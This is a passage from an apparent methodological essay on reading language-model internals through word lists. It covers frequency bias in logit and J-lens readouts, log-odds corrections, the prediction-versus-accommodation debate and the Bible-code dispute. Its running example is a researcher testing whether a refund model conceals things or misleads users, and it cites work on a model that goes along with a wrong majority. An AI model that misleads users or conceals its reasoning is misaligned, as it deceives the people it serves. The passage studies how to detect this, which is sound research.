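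Macocco and colleagues found another source of the same preference for common tokens. In the last layer of each of the eight models they tested, between 4 and 38 of several thousand dimensions have extreme values for most inputs. When they set all the other dimensions to zero and ran the models on 50,000 snippets of text, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of them. When they removed the extreme dimensions instead, the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116, and its accuracy fell from 43 to 34 per cent. The extreme dimensions boosted "the" even in contexts where the model went on to predict "States", so the remaining dimensions had to outweigh that boost. Five of the eight models clearly worked this way. Most of these dimensions are extreme only in the last layer, so they explain common tokens in late readouts better than in middle ones.

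A function word may also appear in a readout because the model is about to output it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the J-lens, divides the outputs that the lens anticipates into predictions of the next few tokens and predictions of important concepts. "But" at the top of a readout could well belong to the first group. It would then mean that a contrast is coming up in the sentence, which is a much less interesting finding than evidence of second thoughts.

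Zhang and colleagues show that function words also matter as inputs. They split the internal states of a Google model into about a million features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and recorded which tokens ever activated each one. The ten most common tokens activated 76 per cent of the features in a middle layer. Common tokens had many more chances to activate a feature, since a single activation anywhere in five million tokens counted. But the paper's examples suggest that the model also uses these tokens to carry information forward. In a prompt about the capital of Russia, the feature for Russia became active again at "the" and at a line break. A readout taken at a comma can therefore be informative, but this doesn't make a comma or a "the" that appears in a readout any more meaningful.

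### An apparent win for the J-lens on GPT-2

A small test from 2026 shows how common tokens can mislead someone reading scores. The tester, who says they are neither an AI researcher nor a developer, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They checked their code first. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, and the derivatives agreed with direct measurements. They then ran 60 new prompts and recorded how high each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction at each layer.

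The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium model, where the one exception depended on a difference of a single rank. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to what the method is for. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

The tester next looked at word frequency and found that the constant GPT-2 adds to each token's score had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Subtracting the constant made both lenses much worse. At the first layer, the median rank of the right token went from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. Some decline was inevitable because the model's own prediction includes the constant, but a decline this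 large suggests that much of the logit lens's good score at the first layer came from favoring common tokens regardless of context.

The tester then kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the J-lens's table of effects and set the rest to zero, hoping to bring out a cleaner structure. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts. The remaining entries came from two dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to produce extreme values. The trimmed lens was giving nearly the same answer whatever the text was. Because the next token often is filler, that answer ranked the right token high enough to beat the logit lens.

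These results are weak evidence about the J-lens itself. The two models are small and date from 2019, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The original paper fitted its lens on a thousand texts, while the tester used at most 150, and one fitting option alone improved the J-lens's early ranks about twentyfold. AI tools helped write all of the code. GPT-2 small is also the model in which Kobayashi and colleagues found that the frequency constant matters most. The seven wins are still a useful warning, because a respectable score required no information about the text. A word list containing a few of those nine tokens would have scored high and very steadily with the same lens.

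### When function words are evidence

Psychologists who study function words would object to throwing them out. Chung and Pennebaker argue that these "junk words" reveal a lot about people because speakers hardly control or remember how they use them. In several of their studies, people who said "I" more often tended to be in a more negative mood. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues analysed 50,000 college admissions essays from more than 25,000 students in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*. According to UT Austin's summary, *Little Words Can Mean A Lot*, heavy users of "I" tended to get lower grades later, and heavy users of "the" and "a" got higher ones. Language Log's *Little words* describes a study of 40 speed dates in which both people wanted to meet again in 33 per cent of the pairs with more similar use of function words, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Function words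 are also often the best evidence in authorship studies. In the 1960s, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used words such as "upon" to work out who had written the disputed *Federalist Papers*.

The objection is correct, but these studies have advantages that the refund researcher lacks. Participants in each study produced the same kind of text, such as an admissions essay or a four-minute chat with a stranger, so differences in genre could not explain the results. The researchers compared how often a word occurred, not whether it occurred at all. They also had a separately recorded outcome, such as grades or a wish to meet again. None of the researchers added "I" to a list of content words and reported the sum.

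Function words can also be meaningful in a language model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to a direction in two models' internal states that seems to be involved in noticing errors. The top ten tokens included "Wait", "Nope" and several Chinese words for "but" and "yet", so "but" would have been a good choice for a list of error-detection words here. The paper has better evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets "but". When more of this direction was added to the models' states, they caught more errors on two sets of problems.

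Negation is harder to handle. If the list omits "not", then "not hidden" counts as "hidden". Including "not" doesn't solve this, because a readout ranks words rather than arranging them in a sentence, so "not" in third place and "hidden" in fifth may be unrelated.

The refund researcher may reasonably count function words if her hypothesis predicts which ones will become more or less common, for example more "I" and fewer articles. She should write down these predictions before she looks at the data. The honest conversations have to match the misleading ones in length, grammar and register, and she should compare rates across whole conversations. She should also report function words and content words separately, so that readers can see whether the evidence for concealment comes only from words like "but".

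### Correcting for frequency

The simplest correction is to remove stop words, the very common words on some standard list. Ni and Zou (2026) did this in *Silent Dissent*, a study of whether a model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the fact behind its original answer. They looked only for content words of at least three letters and left out words like "University" and "Republic", which are not function words but are common in the names they were looking for. They also subtracted the score of an unrelated name of the same kind. In one model, that name reached the top 100 in about 2 to 5 per cent of cases, which gave them a measured base rate.

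Stop-word removal has drawbacks. It deletes "not" and "I" along with "the", but leaves in common content words like "help" and "real". Choosing among the many stop-word lists is another researcher degree of freedom, and a researcher who drops "but" only when it hurts her case is again using a post hoc list. Tf-idf, a common weighting scheme, has a similar effect because it gives zero weight to any word that occurs in every document. As *Weighted log odds ratio*, an online tutorial, points out, this means tf-idf can't detect that one author uses "of the" much more than another.

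The stage at which she removes the stop words also matters. If she removes them after taking the top ten, they have already filled some of the ten places. Suppose function words take 40 per cent of all places in the honest conversations and 48 per cent in the misleading ones. The share left for other words then shrinks from 60 to 52 per cent, and her content words could appear to become 13 per cent rarer for that reason alone. She can avoid this by removing the stop words from the full ranking and then taking the top ten of what remains.

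Another approach is to correct the scores before ranking the tokens. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) removes up to eight of the strongest directions in the unembedding matrix and reports how common the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens are in ordinary text. A correction can change the ranking only if it differs from token to token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) measures every token's score against the same average, taken over the whole vocabulary, which makes the size of a score easier to interpret but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

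She can also keep every word and divide its rate in the readouts by its rate in a reference corpus. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes its token frequencies from 300 billion tokens of text and expresses them per million on a logarithmic scale. It also sorts tokens by type, because punctuation, digits and pieces of code cluster at particular frequencies. For readouts, a better reference would be other readouts, made from ordinary texts with the same lens, layers and cut-off, since a lens produces some tokens unusually often whatever the text. Any such ratio is very unstable for rare words. If she expects a word once in 100,000 slots and happens to see it three times, its ratio is 3.

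Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, dealt with this problem when they looked for the words that distinguish the parties in US Senate speeches. Their method compares the odds of a word in two sets of text after adding some imaginary occurrences, called a prior, to both:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^{A} + \alpha_w}{n^{A} + \alpha_0 - y_w^{A} - \alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^{B} + \alpha_w}{n^{B} + \alpha_0 - y_w^{B} - \alpha_w}$$

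In this formula, $y_w^A$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in set $A$, and $n^A$ is the number of all words in that set. The imaginary occurrences of the word are $\alpha_w$, in proportion to its frequency in a reference corpus, and $\alpha_0$ is their total over all words. The prior is "informative" because it reflects how common each word really is. The last step divides the result by its approximate standard error:

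$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{A} + \alpha_w} + \dfrac{1}{y_w^{B} + \alpha_w}}}$$

The table applies this to three words, with 100,000 slots per condition. The prior adds 10,000 imaginary slots to each condition, containing 100 occurrences of "but", 1 of "fake" and 0.1 of "sham".

| Word | Honest | Misleading | Difference | Ratio | $z_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "but" | 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
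| "fake" | 10 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 3.0 |
| "sham" | 0 | 2 | 2 | infinite | 0.9 |

Each method puts a different word first. The plain difference puts "but" first, and *Classy words*, a tutorial on these formulas, advises against using the plain difference because it favours very frequent words. The ratio puts "sham" first, based on two occurrences. The weighted score puts "fake" first, the only one of the three words with both a large change and enough occurrences to make that change credible.

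The method corrects for chance but not for differences in grammar. If "but" had appeared 1,200 times in the misleading conversations, its $z_w$ would be 4.1, higher than that of "fake", and she could not tell from the score whether the cause was concealment or a style with more contrasts. To separate the two, she needs matched conversations, or decoy lists whose words are as common as hers. The standard error is also valid only if the slots are independent, so repeats across neighbouring layers make every $z_w$ in the table too large.

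Monroe and colleagues designed the score to select words as well as evaluate them, so it is tempting to build a list with it. If the refund researcher keeps the twelve words with the highest $z_w$ and then counts them in the same conversations, her list is still post hoc, even though she used a better formula to choose it.

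## Does it matter when a word list was chosen?

Suppose two researchers study the refund model using the same readouts and the same twelve words, and each counts 24 hits before misleading answers and 8 before honest ones. One chose her words in January, before the readouts existed, and sealed them in an envelope. The other chose hers in March, after reading the readouts. Most people would trust the January count more, even though the words, readouts and totals are identical and sealing the list can't have changed anything inside the model.

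Philosophers have long argued over the same puzzle about scientific theories. Howson (1988), in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, starts from an example of Carl Hempel's. Johann Balmer devised a formula that gave the wavelengths of the measured lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and also of further lines that he did not know about. Hempel asked whether these further lines would have confirmed the formula as strongly if Balmer had had them from the start. Philosophers say that Balmer accommodated the lines he built the formula from and predicted the others.

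Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell defended a view of this kind in the nineteenth century because he thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

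### The argument for a difference

Applied to word lists, the argument has three premises:

1. A result favours a hypothesis over its rivals only so far as it is more probable under the hypothesis than under the rivals.
2. The result includes how the researcher came to choose the list, if anyone knows this.
3. A list fitted to the readouts would have matched them under the rivals too.

If all three are true, the March list was about as likely to match the readouts whether or not the model conceals anything, so the match is hardly evidence of concealment. If the model conceals nothing, the January list could easily have failed to match, so its match is evidence of concealment.

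Premise 1 is the likelihood ratio again, and Bayesians on both sides of the dispute accept it. Premise 2 answers the common objection that the date can't matter because the probability of a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, points out that this doesn't follow, because a reader's evidence can include the fact that somebody predicted the result. Swinburne (1997) rejects predictivism in *Predictivism*, but he agrees that the order of events is evidence for anyone who knows it, and denies only that it normally makes a difference.

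Premise 3 is less secure, because researchers can fit a list to the readouts closely, loosely or not at all. The refund researcher was bound to succeed because she kept only words from the misleading side. She could have failed if she had read the readouts and then written the same list she would have written without them.

### Prediction as evidence about the person who made it

Maher supports predictivism with an imagined experiment. Someone watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. People give that prediction a probability of about one half. Someone else predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. People are then nearly certain that the 100th will be heads.

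The claim about the 100 tosses and the 99 results that support it are the same in both cases, but we can infer different things about the speaker from those results. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability $0.5^{99}$, or about one in $6 \times 10^{29}$. Even if only one person in a billion could reliably foresee coin tosses, someone who predicted 99 correctly would almost certainly be one of them. Reading back known results doesn't require that ability, so it isn't evidence of it.

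Maher finds the same pattern in the history of chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleev's 1871 periodic table contained 62 elements, and he predicted three more that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical, partly because earlier searches for patterns among the elements had done badly. After they discovered two of the three, gallium and then scandium, they became much more confident in his remaining prediction. Maher argues that adding two elements to the 62 already known can't explain such a large change unless the chemists gave special weight to successful predictions.

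On this account, the January researcher's success is evidence that she knows something about how concealment shows up in readouts. The evidence is weak, since one good score is much less telling than 99 correctly predicted coin tosses, but it should make her next list a little more credible. The March researcher's success is no reason to find that researcher's next list more credible.

Maher says that his result holds only under certain conditions. If a reader is already certain that a researcher's way of choosing words is perfect, or that it is no better than random, a successful prediction can't change that opinion, so prediction has no advantage. The advantage can even reverse. Suppose an experimenter has already tossed the coin 100 times and shows people the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads. Being shown the results is then itself a reason to expect heads.

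### The objection that support is timeless

Swinburne calls his position the timeless view and says that Howson and the physicist Allan Franklin share it. He imagines 1,000 pieces of metal that all expand when heated. The hypothesis that all metals do so is simple and explains every case, and Swinburne can't see why it should matter whether someone proposed it before or after the heating. He also cites Yuval Ne'eman, who co-invented a classification of particles called the eightfold way. Ne'eman said that the omega-minus particle would have supported his scheme just as well if physicists had found it first.

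Howson agrees with the usual verdict about the coin tosses, but in *Reply to Hudson* (2007) he holds that it doesn't carry over to Mendeleev, whose theory implied the new elements no matter when they were discovered. If no other theory made them probable, that alone made them strong evidence for his. Maher had already rejected this argument in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction* (1993), though he conceded that those who deny the value of prediction may have grasped "a grain of truth".

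The timeless view has a precise counterpart for word lists. Let $D$ be all the readouts, $S$ the list and $C$ the hypothesis of concealment. Then the likelihood ratio for everything the reader knows is

$$\frac{P(D,S \mid C)}{P(D,S \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D, C)}{P(S \mid D, \text{not } C)}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the readouts, and the second is what the list adds. The March researcher took her words from the readouts. Given the same readouts, she would have written the same words whether or not the model conceals anything, so the second factor is 1. If the January researcher only guessed, it is 1 for her too. The two researchers' evidence is then equal, and the envelope makes no difference.

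The second factor can exceed 1 if the January researcher knew something about how concealment affects readouts. John Maynard Keynes made much the same point in 1921. He called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and thought it was appealing because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it. If they don't, he thought, a lucky guess is no better supported for having been made first.

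This is a strong objection, but it requires a reader who can work out the first factor. She would need all the readouts, and she would need to know how likely each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary is to appear in them with and without concealment. Nobody has those figures, so researchers use a word list instead, picking a few tokens and assuming that concealment makes them more common. If they base that assumption on the readouts, the same readouts can't also show that it was right.

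### Adjustable parameters and the orbit of Mercury

Worrall gives a fuller account of why fitted evidence is weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a theory as a core claim plus free parameters, which are details the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. Because the pattern was used to supply the wavelength, it supports the completed theory only if there is other evidence for the wave theory.

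A word list can be a free parameter in this sense. The core claim is that the model conceals things and that this raises some unspecified words in the readouts. The researcher then uses the readouts to fill in which words. This shows her which words concealment would raise if the model conceals things. To learn whether it does, she needs either a theory that implies those words or another result that she did not use to choose them.

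Howson works this out in numbers, though he draws a different lesson. Suppose two rival theories of concealment each have a probability of 10 per cent. Theory A implies that the twelve words will be more common before misleading answers. Theory B implies only that some words will be. The twelve words do turn out to be more common, a result that had a probability of 20 per cent both overall and under theory B.

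| | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10% | 50% |
| Theory B, words left open | 10% | 10% |
| Theory B with the twelve words filled in | 2% | 10% |

Theory A gains 40 percentage points, while the filled-in version of theory B gains eight. That version can never become more probable than theory B was at the start. The result still supports it, though, and Howson uses this against Worrall's early claim that evidence used to construct a theory fails to support it. His simplest counterexample is an urn. If someone takes out all the balls and counts them, the count completely establishes what proportion were white, even though the hypothesis came from that same count. A theory that predicted the result also doesn't always gain more than one that was filled in afterward. If theory A had started at 1 per cent because it was far-fetched, it would have risen only to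 5.

The orbit of Mercury shows that how strongly evidence supports a theory can't depend on which came first. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, shifts slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity implies given the known planets. Astronomers had known this for decades when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity gives the right value. Physicists count it as strong evidence for his theory because he had nothing to adjust. Howson notes that defenders of Newton could get the same value by supposing a cloud of dust near the sun, of whatever density was needed. The evidence was equally old for both theories, but only the Newtonian one could have accommodated a different value just as easily.

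Old evidence also causes a technical difficulty for Bayesians. If someone is already certain of a result, its probability is 1, and Bayes' rule then leaves the probability of every hypothesis unchanged. Mercury's orbit would have been no evidence for general relativity. Howson's early answer was to use the probabilities of someone who did not yet know the result. In 2017 he wrote that the subjective form of Bayesianism, on which probabilities are personal degrees of belief, can't solve the problem. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) describes this change of mind as surprising. He still defended a different Bayesian solution in *Putting on the Garber Style*.

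Worrall later shifted the emphasis from whether a theorist used the evidence to whether she needed it. This answers critics who said that support should not depend on what a theorist was thinking. It also helps with word lists. If the March researcher could have chosen the same twelve words from the idea of concealment alone, the readouts still count in her favour, even if she looked at them first. They don't count in her favour if the list includes "masked" and leaves out "veiled" only because of what she saw.

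### Could the list have failed?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks instead whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Some philosophers argue that a hypothesis built to fit the data can't have passed such a test, because it was certain to fit "no matter what". Mayo replies that this phrase could mean either that the hypothesis would fit whatever the data were or that it would fit whether or not it was true, and that only the second is damaging.

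Her example is the average test score of a class, found by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of students. This method produces a figure that fits the scores whatever they are, but a wrong figure would not fit them. Some post hoc claims about readouts are like this. If the researcher has counted correctly, the claim "These 18 words appear before misleading answers and never before honest ones" is beyond dispute. The claim "The model is concealing something" is still open to dispute, because the researcher would have found such words whether or not it was.

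Mayo contrasts the class average with a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so picking them out afterwards as findings is not a severe test. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that she applies one definition of severity to the class average and another to the correlations. She answered that both express the same idea. The way she applies severity to the correlations is the relevant one for word lists, because the question is how often choosing words this way produces a good score when there is no real effect.

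Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of accommodation to overfitting, or fitting a theory so closely to the chance features of one data set that it does worse on the next. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory on some of the data and predicts the rest correctly, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If readers don't know what the theories are, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to do better than Annie's on new data, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed. Who predicted what makes no difference if Penny and Annie have the same theory, or if readers can measure directly how well each theory balances fit against simplicity.

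One such measure is the Akaike information criterion, in the form

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best version of the model}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. In the earlier example without any effect, 36 of the 200 candidate words appeared on one side only, 18 on each. Treating them all as fair coins gives a score of 36 × log 0.5, or about −25, with nothing to subtract. Giving each word its own probability of appearing on the misleading side fits perfectly, but it costs 36 parameters, so the score is −36. The fair coins win despite the worse fit.

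If a sealed list of 18 words had all appeared on the misleading side, the fair-coin model would score −12.5. A model with one shared probability for the whole list would fit perfectly and score −1, which is the penalty for its one parameter. These numbers are only illustrative, because the criterion is an approximation for large samples and each word here appears once.

The January and March lists are the same twelve words, so they will get the same score on next month's conversations. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, a reader who has the words, the readouts and a good way to correct for overfitting can ignore the envelope. The envelope is useful to a reader who has only the two totals, because she can't make that correction.

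### Three hard cases

Some hypotheses leave no choice about the words. If the hypothesis is that a model has identified the animal that spins webs as a spider, the list has to be "spider". Marc Lange describes a similar variation on Maher's coin example, in which the first 99 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. People then trust someone who saw those tosses to continue the pattern about as much as someone who predicted them, because the pattern is obvious and nobody had to invent it. In the same way, a spider list written after seeing the results is as good as one written before. But this doesn't hold if the researcher first saw "spider" and only then decided that the model was representing spiders. She might have noticed any of 500 animals and formed a hypothesis to match, so she still had a choice of hypothesis even though each one fixed the word.

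In another case, someone writes the list after the readouts exist but has never seen or heard anything about them. This list seems to deserve as much weight as one sealed before the readouts existed, because it would have been the same if they had come out differently. Worrall would agree, since he has always denied that time order matters in itself, and he does so again in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014). Mayo would also agree, because the list was as likely to fail as a sealed one. Someone who thinks the date itself matters would have to give the list less weight.

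Suppose the researcher had sealed fifty different lists of concealment words in January, opened them all in March, and shown her colleagues only the one with the best result. The date on that envelope would be genuine, but the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92 per cent with fifty independent lists, up from 64 per cent with 20. Howson gives a more extreme example, in which so many computers print different sequences of coin tosses that one of them is certain to be right. That match wouldn't show that the computer can predict coin tosses.

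It matters what was in the other 49 envelopes. If they held lists for 49 other hypotheses, such as anger or boredom, then the concealment list is still just as unlikely to succeed without concealment, and the likelihood ratio for concealment stays at 12, assuming the researcher reports one of the successful lists at random. But a hypothesis that was only one of fifty ideas should have a lower starting probability than one that somebody had reason to suspect. If it starts at 2 per cent, a ratio of 12 raises it only to about 20 per cent.

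### What the date is a sign of

With the same illustrative probabilities as before, the cases compare as follows.

| How the researcher got the list | Written before the results? | Chance of success without concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, the only one | Yes | 5% |
| Best of fifty sealed lists for concealment | Yes | 92% |
| Chosen freely from the readouts | No | 90% |
| Only one sensible content, hypothesis fixed beforehand | No | 5% |
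| Written by someone who knew nothing of the results | No | 5% |

The last column tracks how freely someone could have fitted the reported list to the results, either by choosing its words or by picking it from several lists, rather than when the list was chosen. Most of the philosophers in this dispute could accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak predictivism" for the view that prediction matters only as a symptom of something else, and quotes Roger White's remark that this version "is not controversial".

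A late choice can even be a sign of better evidence. Swinburne mentions a card-sharper who bets on the order of a pack that a rival shuffles. His bet is more believable if he makes it after the shuffle, when he may know something. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated when a scientist built her hypothesis to fit them than when she predicted them. The January researcher has a reason to want her prediction to come true, and she can still try other cut-offs and layers until it does.

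Dates remain useful because it is hard to observe how freely a researcher chose the words. Peter Lipton argued that scientists who adjust a theory to fit awkward data are poor judges of how natural the adjustment is. The March researcher may sincerely believe that she would have thought of "masked" without seeing it in the readouts, but she has no way to find out. Readers can check the date on a list, but they also need to know how many lists there were.

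## Bible codes, emotion counts and brain scans

A 1994 article in *Statistical Science* claimed that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains the names of famous rabbis close to the dates on which they were born or died, though the book is far older than any of them. Mathematicians spent years arguing over who had chosen the list of rabbis' names, when, and how freely.

### Rabbis' names in Genesis

An equidistant letter sequence is a word spelled out by evenly spaced letters in a text, such as every fiftieth letter from some starting point, ignoring the spaces between words. Any long text contains many of them by chance. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) arranged the Unabomber's manifesto in rows of 158 letters and found "mail" and "bombs" close together.

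Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, asked whether related words lie closer together in Genesis than they would by chance. They selected the 32 rabbis whose entries in an encyclopedia of great Jewish men were between 1.5 and 3 columns long and gave a date of birth or death. They paired each rabbi's names, titles and acronyms ("appellations") with several ways of writing the day and month of his birth or death. The 102 appellations made about 300 word pairs.

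To score a pair of words, they wrapped the text around a cylinder, so that letters far apart in the text could be neighbours, and measured how compactly the two words lay. They repeated this with up to 124 distorted versions of the pair, made by shifting the spacing of the last three letters of each word by up to two places. The pair's score is the share of all versions, including the true one, that lay at least as compactly as the true one, so the best possible score is 1/125.

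They summarised the scores in two ways, by counting those of 0.2 or less and by multiplying all of them together. Repeating this without appellations of the form "Rabbi X" gave them four measures. They then dealt the dates out to the rabbis at random 999,999 times and recalculated the measures each time. If $r_i$ is the rank of the true matching on measure $i$ among these million results, the p-value is

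$$p = 4 \times \min_i \frac{r_i}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The factor of 4 allows for picking the best of four measures. The ranks were 453, 5, 570 and 4, so $p$ is 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000. In an equally long passage from a Hebrew *War and Peace*, the best rank was an unremarkable 277,103.

The result was hard to dismiss because the 32 rabbis were a second sample. The team had begun with 34 rabbis with longer entries, and the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a new experiment on new people. Witztum and colleagues wrote that they drew the second list "without changing anything else". The journal's editor, Robert Kass, reported that the referees were baffled, and he offered the paper to readers as "a challenging puzzle".

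### How many names a rabbi has

The paper used a rule to select the rabbis but gave no comparable rule for what to call them. McKay and colleagues point out that one man can be called John F. Kennedy, Jack Kennedy, JFK or Mr. President. Rabbis have even more names, because acronyms such as "Rambam" for Maimonides are common and many names have several spellings. Witztum and colleagues used far fewer than half of their rabbis' existing names.

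Even if the only choice were between two acceptable spellings for each of the 32 rabbis, there would be $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible lists. If Genesis contains no code and each list has one chance in 60,000 of doing as well as the published one, about 70,000 of them will do so on average. Overlapping lists tend to succeed or fail together, so the number could be much higher or lower in any one text.

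The result also depended on very few names. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakened it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One appellation strengthened it tenfold, and the five most influential together strengthened it by a factor of 860.

In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, Bar-Natan and McKay (1997) tried to make a list of appellations that would produce a significant result in *War and Peace* instead of Genesis. They kept 83 of the original appellations, dropped 20 and added 29, often just replacing one valid spelling with another. The new list gave a significance level of 1 in a million in *War and Peace* and no notable result in Genesis. They claimed to have made no more mistakes than the original team.

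This shows that somebody could have produced the Genesis result by choosing names. McKay and colleagues treat whether anybody did as a separate question, and part of their answer concerns the dates. Hebrew has at least eight regular ways of writing a day and month, and the Genesis team used three. The table gives each form's best rank on its own, as a fraction of all shuffles. The English versions are approximate.

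| Date form | Used in 1994? | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May 1st" | Yes | 0.17 | 0.00002 |
| "on May 1st" | Yes | 0.000008 | 0.009 |
| "1st of May" | Yes | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| "on 1st of May" | No | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Four others | No | 0.28 to 0.71 | 0.05 to 0.62 |

The eight forms allow 255 combinations. McKay and colleagues tried them all on four measures of success, two for each list of rabbis. The original team's combination came first on two measures, third on another and sixth on the last.

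The critics also made many small changes to the distance formula, and only a small fraction strengthened the result. If someone picks names that do well under one formula, other formulas will tend to give weaker results with those names, even if nobody considered those formulas. The critics don't accuse the team of having tried them all. Witztum replied that the analysis was invalid or proved something else. In 2002 the critics rejected his arguments but questioned one of their own earlier conclusions, according to their web page *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation*.

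The results for the two lists of rabbis were also suspiciously similar. On the measure that multiplies the scores together, the lists had originally given 1.29 and 1.15 billionths, a ratio of 1.12. McKay and colleagues pooled the 66 rabbis and repeatedly split them at random into groups of 34 and 32. The median ratio was about 700, and fewer than one split in a hundred gave a ratio as small as 1.12. Even a real code would not make the two lists agree so closely. But the critics had noticed the similarity before they thought of testing it, so they warn against concluding too much from it. They then examined a second experiment, which used the rabbis' cities instead of their dates, and found an agreement that random splits matched less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

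The shuffling test was not entirely fixed in advance either. Diaconis had proposed a different version, which gives results hundreds of times weaker on the same data. McKay and colleagues say the team ran its own version without Diaconis noticing, though Witztum disputes their account of the test's history.

### Had an independent expert fixed the list?

This freedom would not matter if the person who chose the appellations had worked alone and known nothing about the distances. The 1994 paper attributes the list to S. Z. Havlin, a professor of bibliography at Bar-Ilan University, who prepared it with the help of a computer search of a database of rabbinical literature. McKay and colleagues found that the list omitted many appellations in the database and included some that were not in it, although many readers had taken the computer search to mean that the selection was mechanical.

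The early documents give a different account of who chose the names. In a 1985 lecture, Rips said, "We took every possible variation we could think of", and did not mention Havlin. The team's drafts from 1986 and 1987 thank Havlin only for advice. The earliest clear statement McKay and colleagues could find that Havlin made the list dates from about 1992. In 1996 Havlin certified that he had prepared the lists on his own. He also said that he had made several mistakes, had relied partly on scholarly intuition, and might decide some cases differently if he did the work again.

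In *A Refutation Refuted* (1998), Witztum insists that the team prepared the list in advance by an objective procedure and that Havlin determined the names. Harold Gans, who ran the cities experiment, adds that Havlin received no feedback or coaching from the team. In *Brief notes on Gans' Primer*, the critics call this account the "official history" and reply that nobody has documented it.

Witztum agrees with his critics that a list compiled without rules set beforehand can seem to succeed in any text, because its author can present the successes and suppress the failures. For that reason he gives no weight to the *War and Peace* list, which he says broke Havlin's rules. McKay and colleagues answer that most of those rules first appeared in Havlin's letter of 1996, nine or ten years after the lists, so they may only rationalise choices he had already made. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar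 at Havlin's university, found "no essential difference" between the two lists. In *Concerning Witztum's response to our article*, the critics quote Witztum's objection that Cohen is no expert in rabbinical bibliography.

The documents do not show what Havlin knew in the 1980s, but other experts can make new lists. McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian of the rabbinate at Tel-Aviv University, to list appellations for the 32 rabbis without consulting the published ones. With his list, 23 per cent of shuffles did at least as well as the unshuffled data on the best of the four measures. For 26 rabbis whom nobody had used before, the figure was 40 per cent.

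The critics then let him study the team's first list and asked him to match its style in a corrected version of the second. The best rank was now 25 per cent. After they pointed out some remaining differences in style and he made changes, the overall p-value was 0.066. This was the best result of the series, but the p-value was still about 4,000 times as large as the original.

Witztum alleged that the critics had conducted these experiments improperly and that the results supported the codes. McKay and Kalai deny this in *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment*. The critics' web page also mentions that a committee of supporters and sceptics later made two attempts using data from independent experts and found no trace of a code. Cross-Currents' *Well, Not Quite Settled* reproduces a statement by Robert Aumann, who had handled the paper at the journal that first rejected it. He wrote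 that he had thought the case for the codes "ironclad" for many years before the opponents' work appeared.

The problem in this case is that the words could be chosen freely. A fresh sample of rabbis did not fix this, because each new rabbi came with a new set of names to choose from, just as new patients do not fix a clinical trial whose investigators can still switch outcomes. In two unpublished papers, the team reported seven more experiments, of which only one failed. According to McKay and colleagues, it was the only one of the seven with no freedom in its design.

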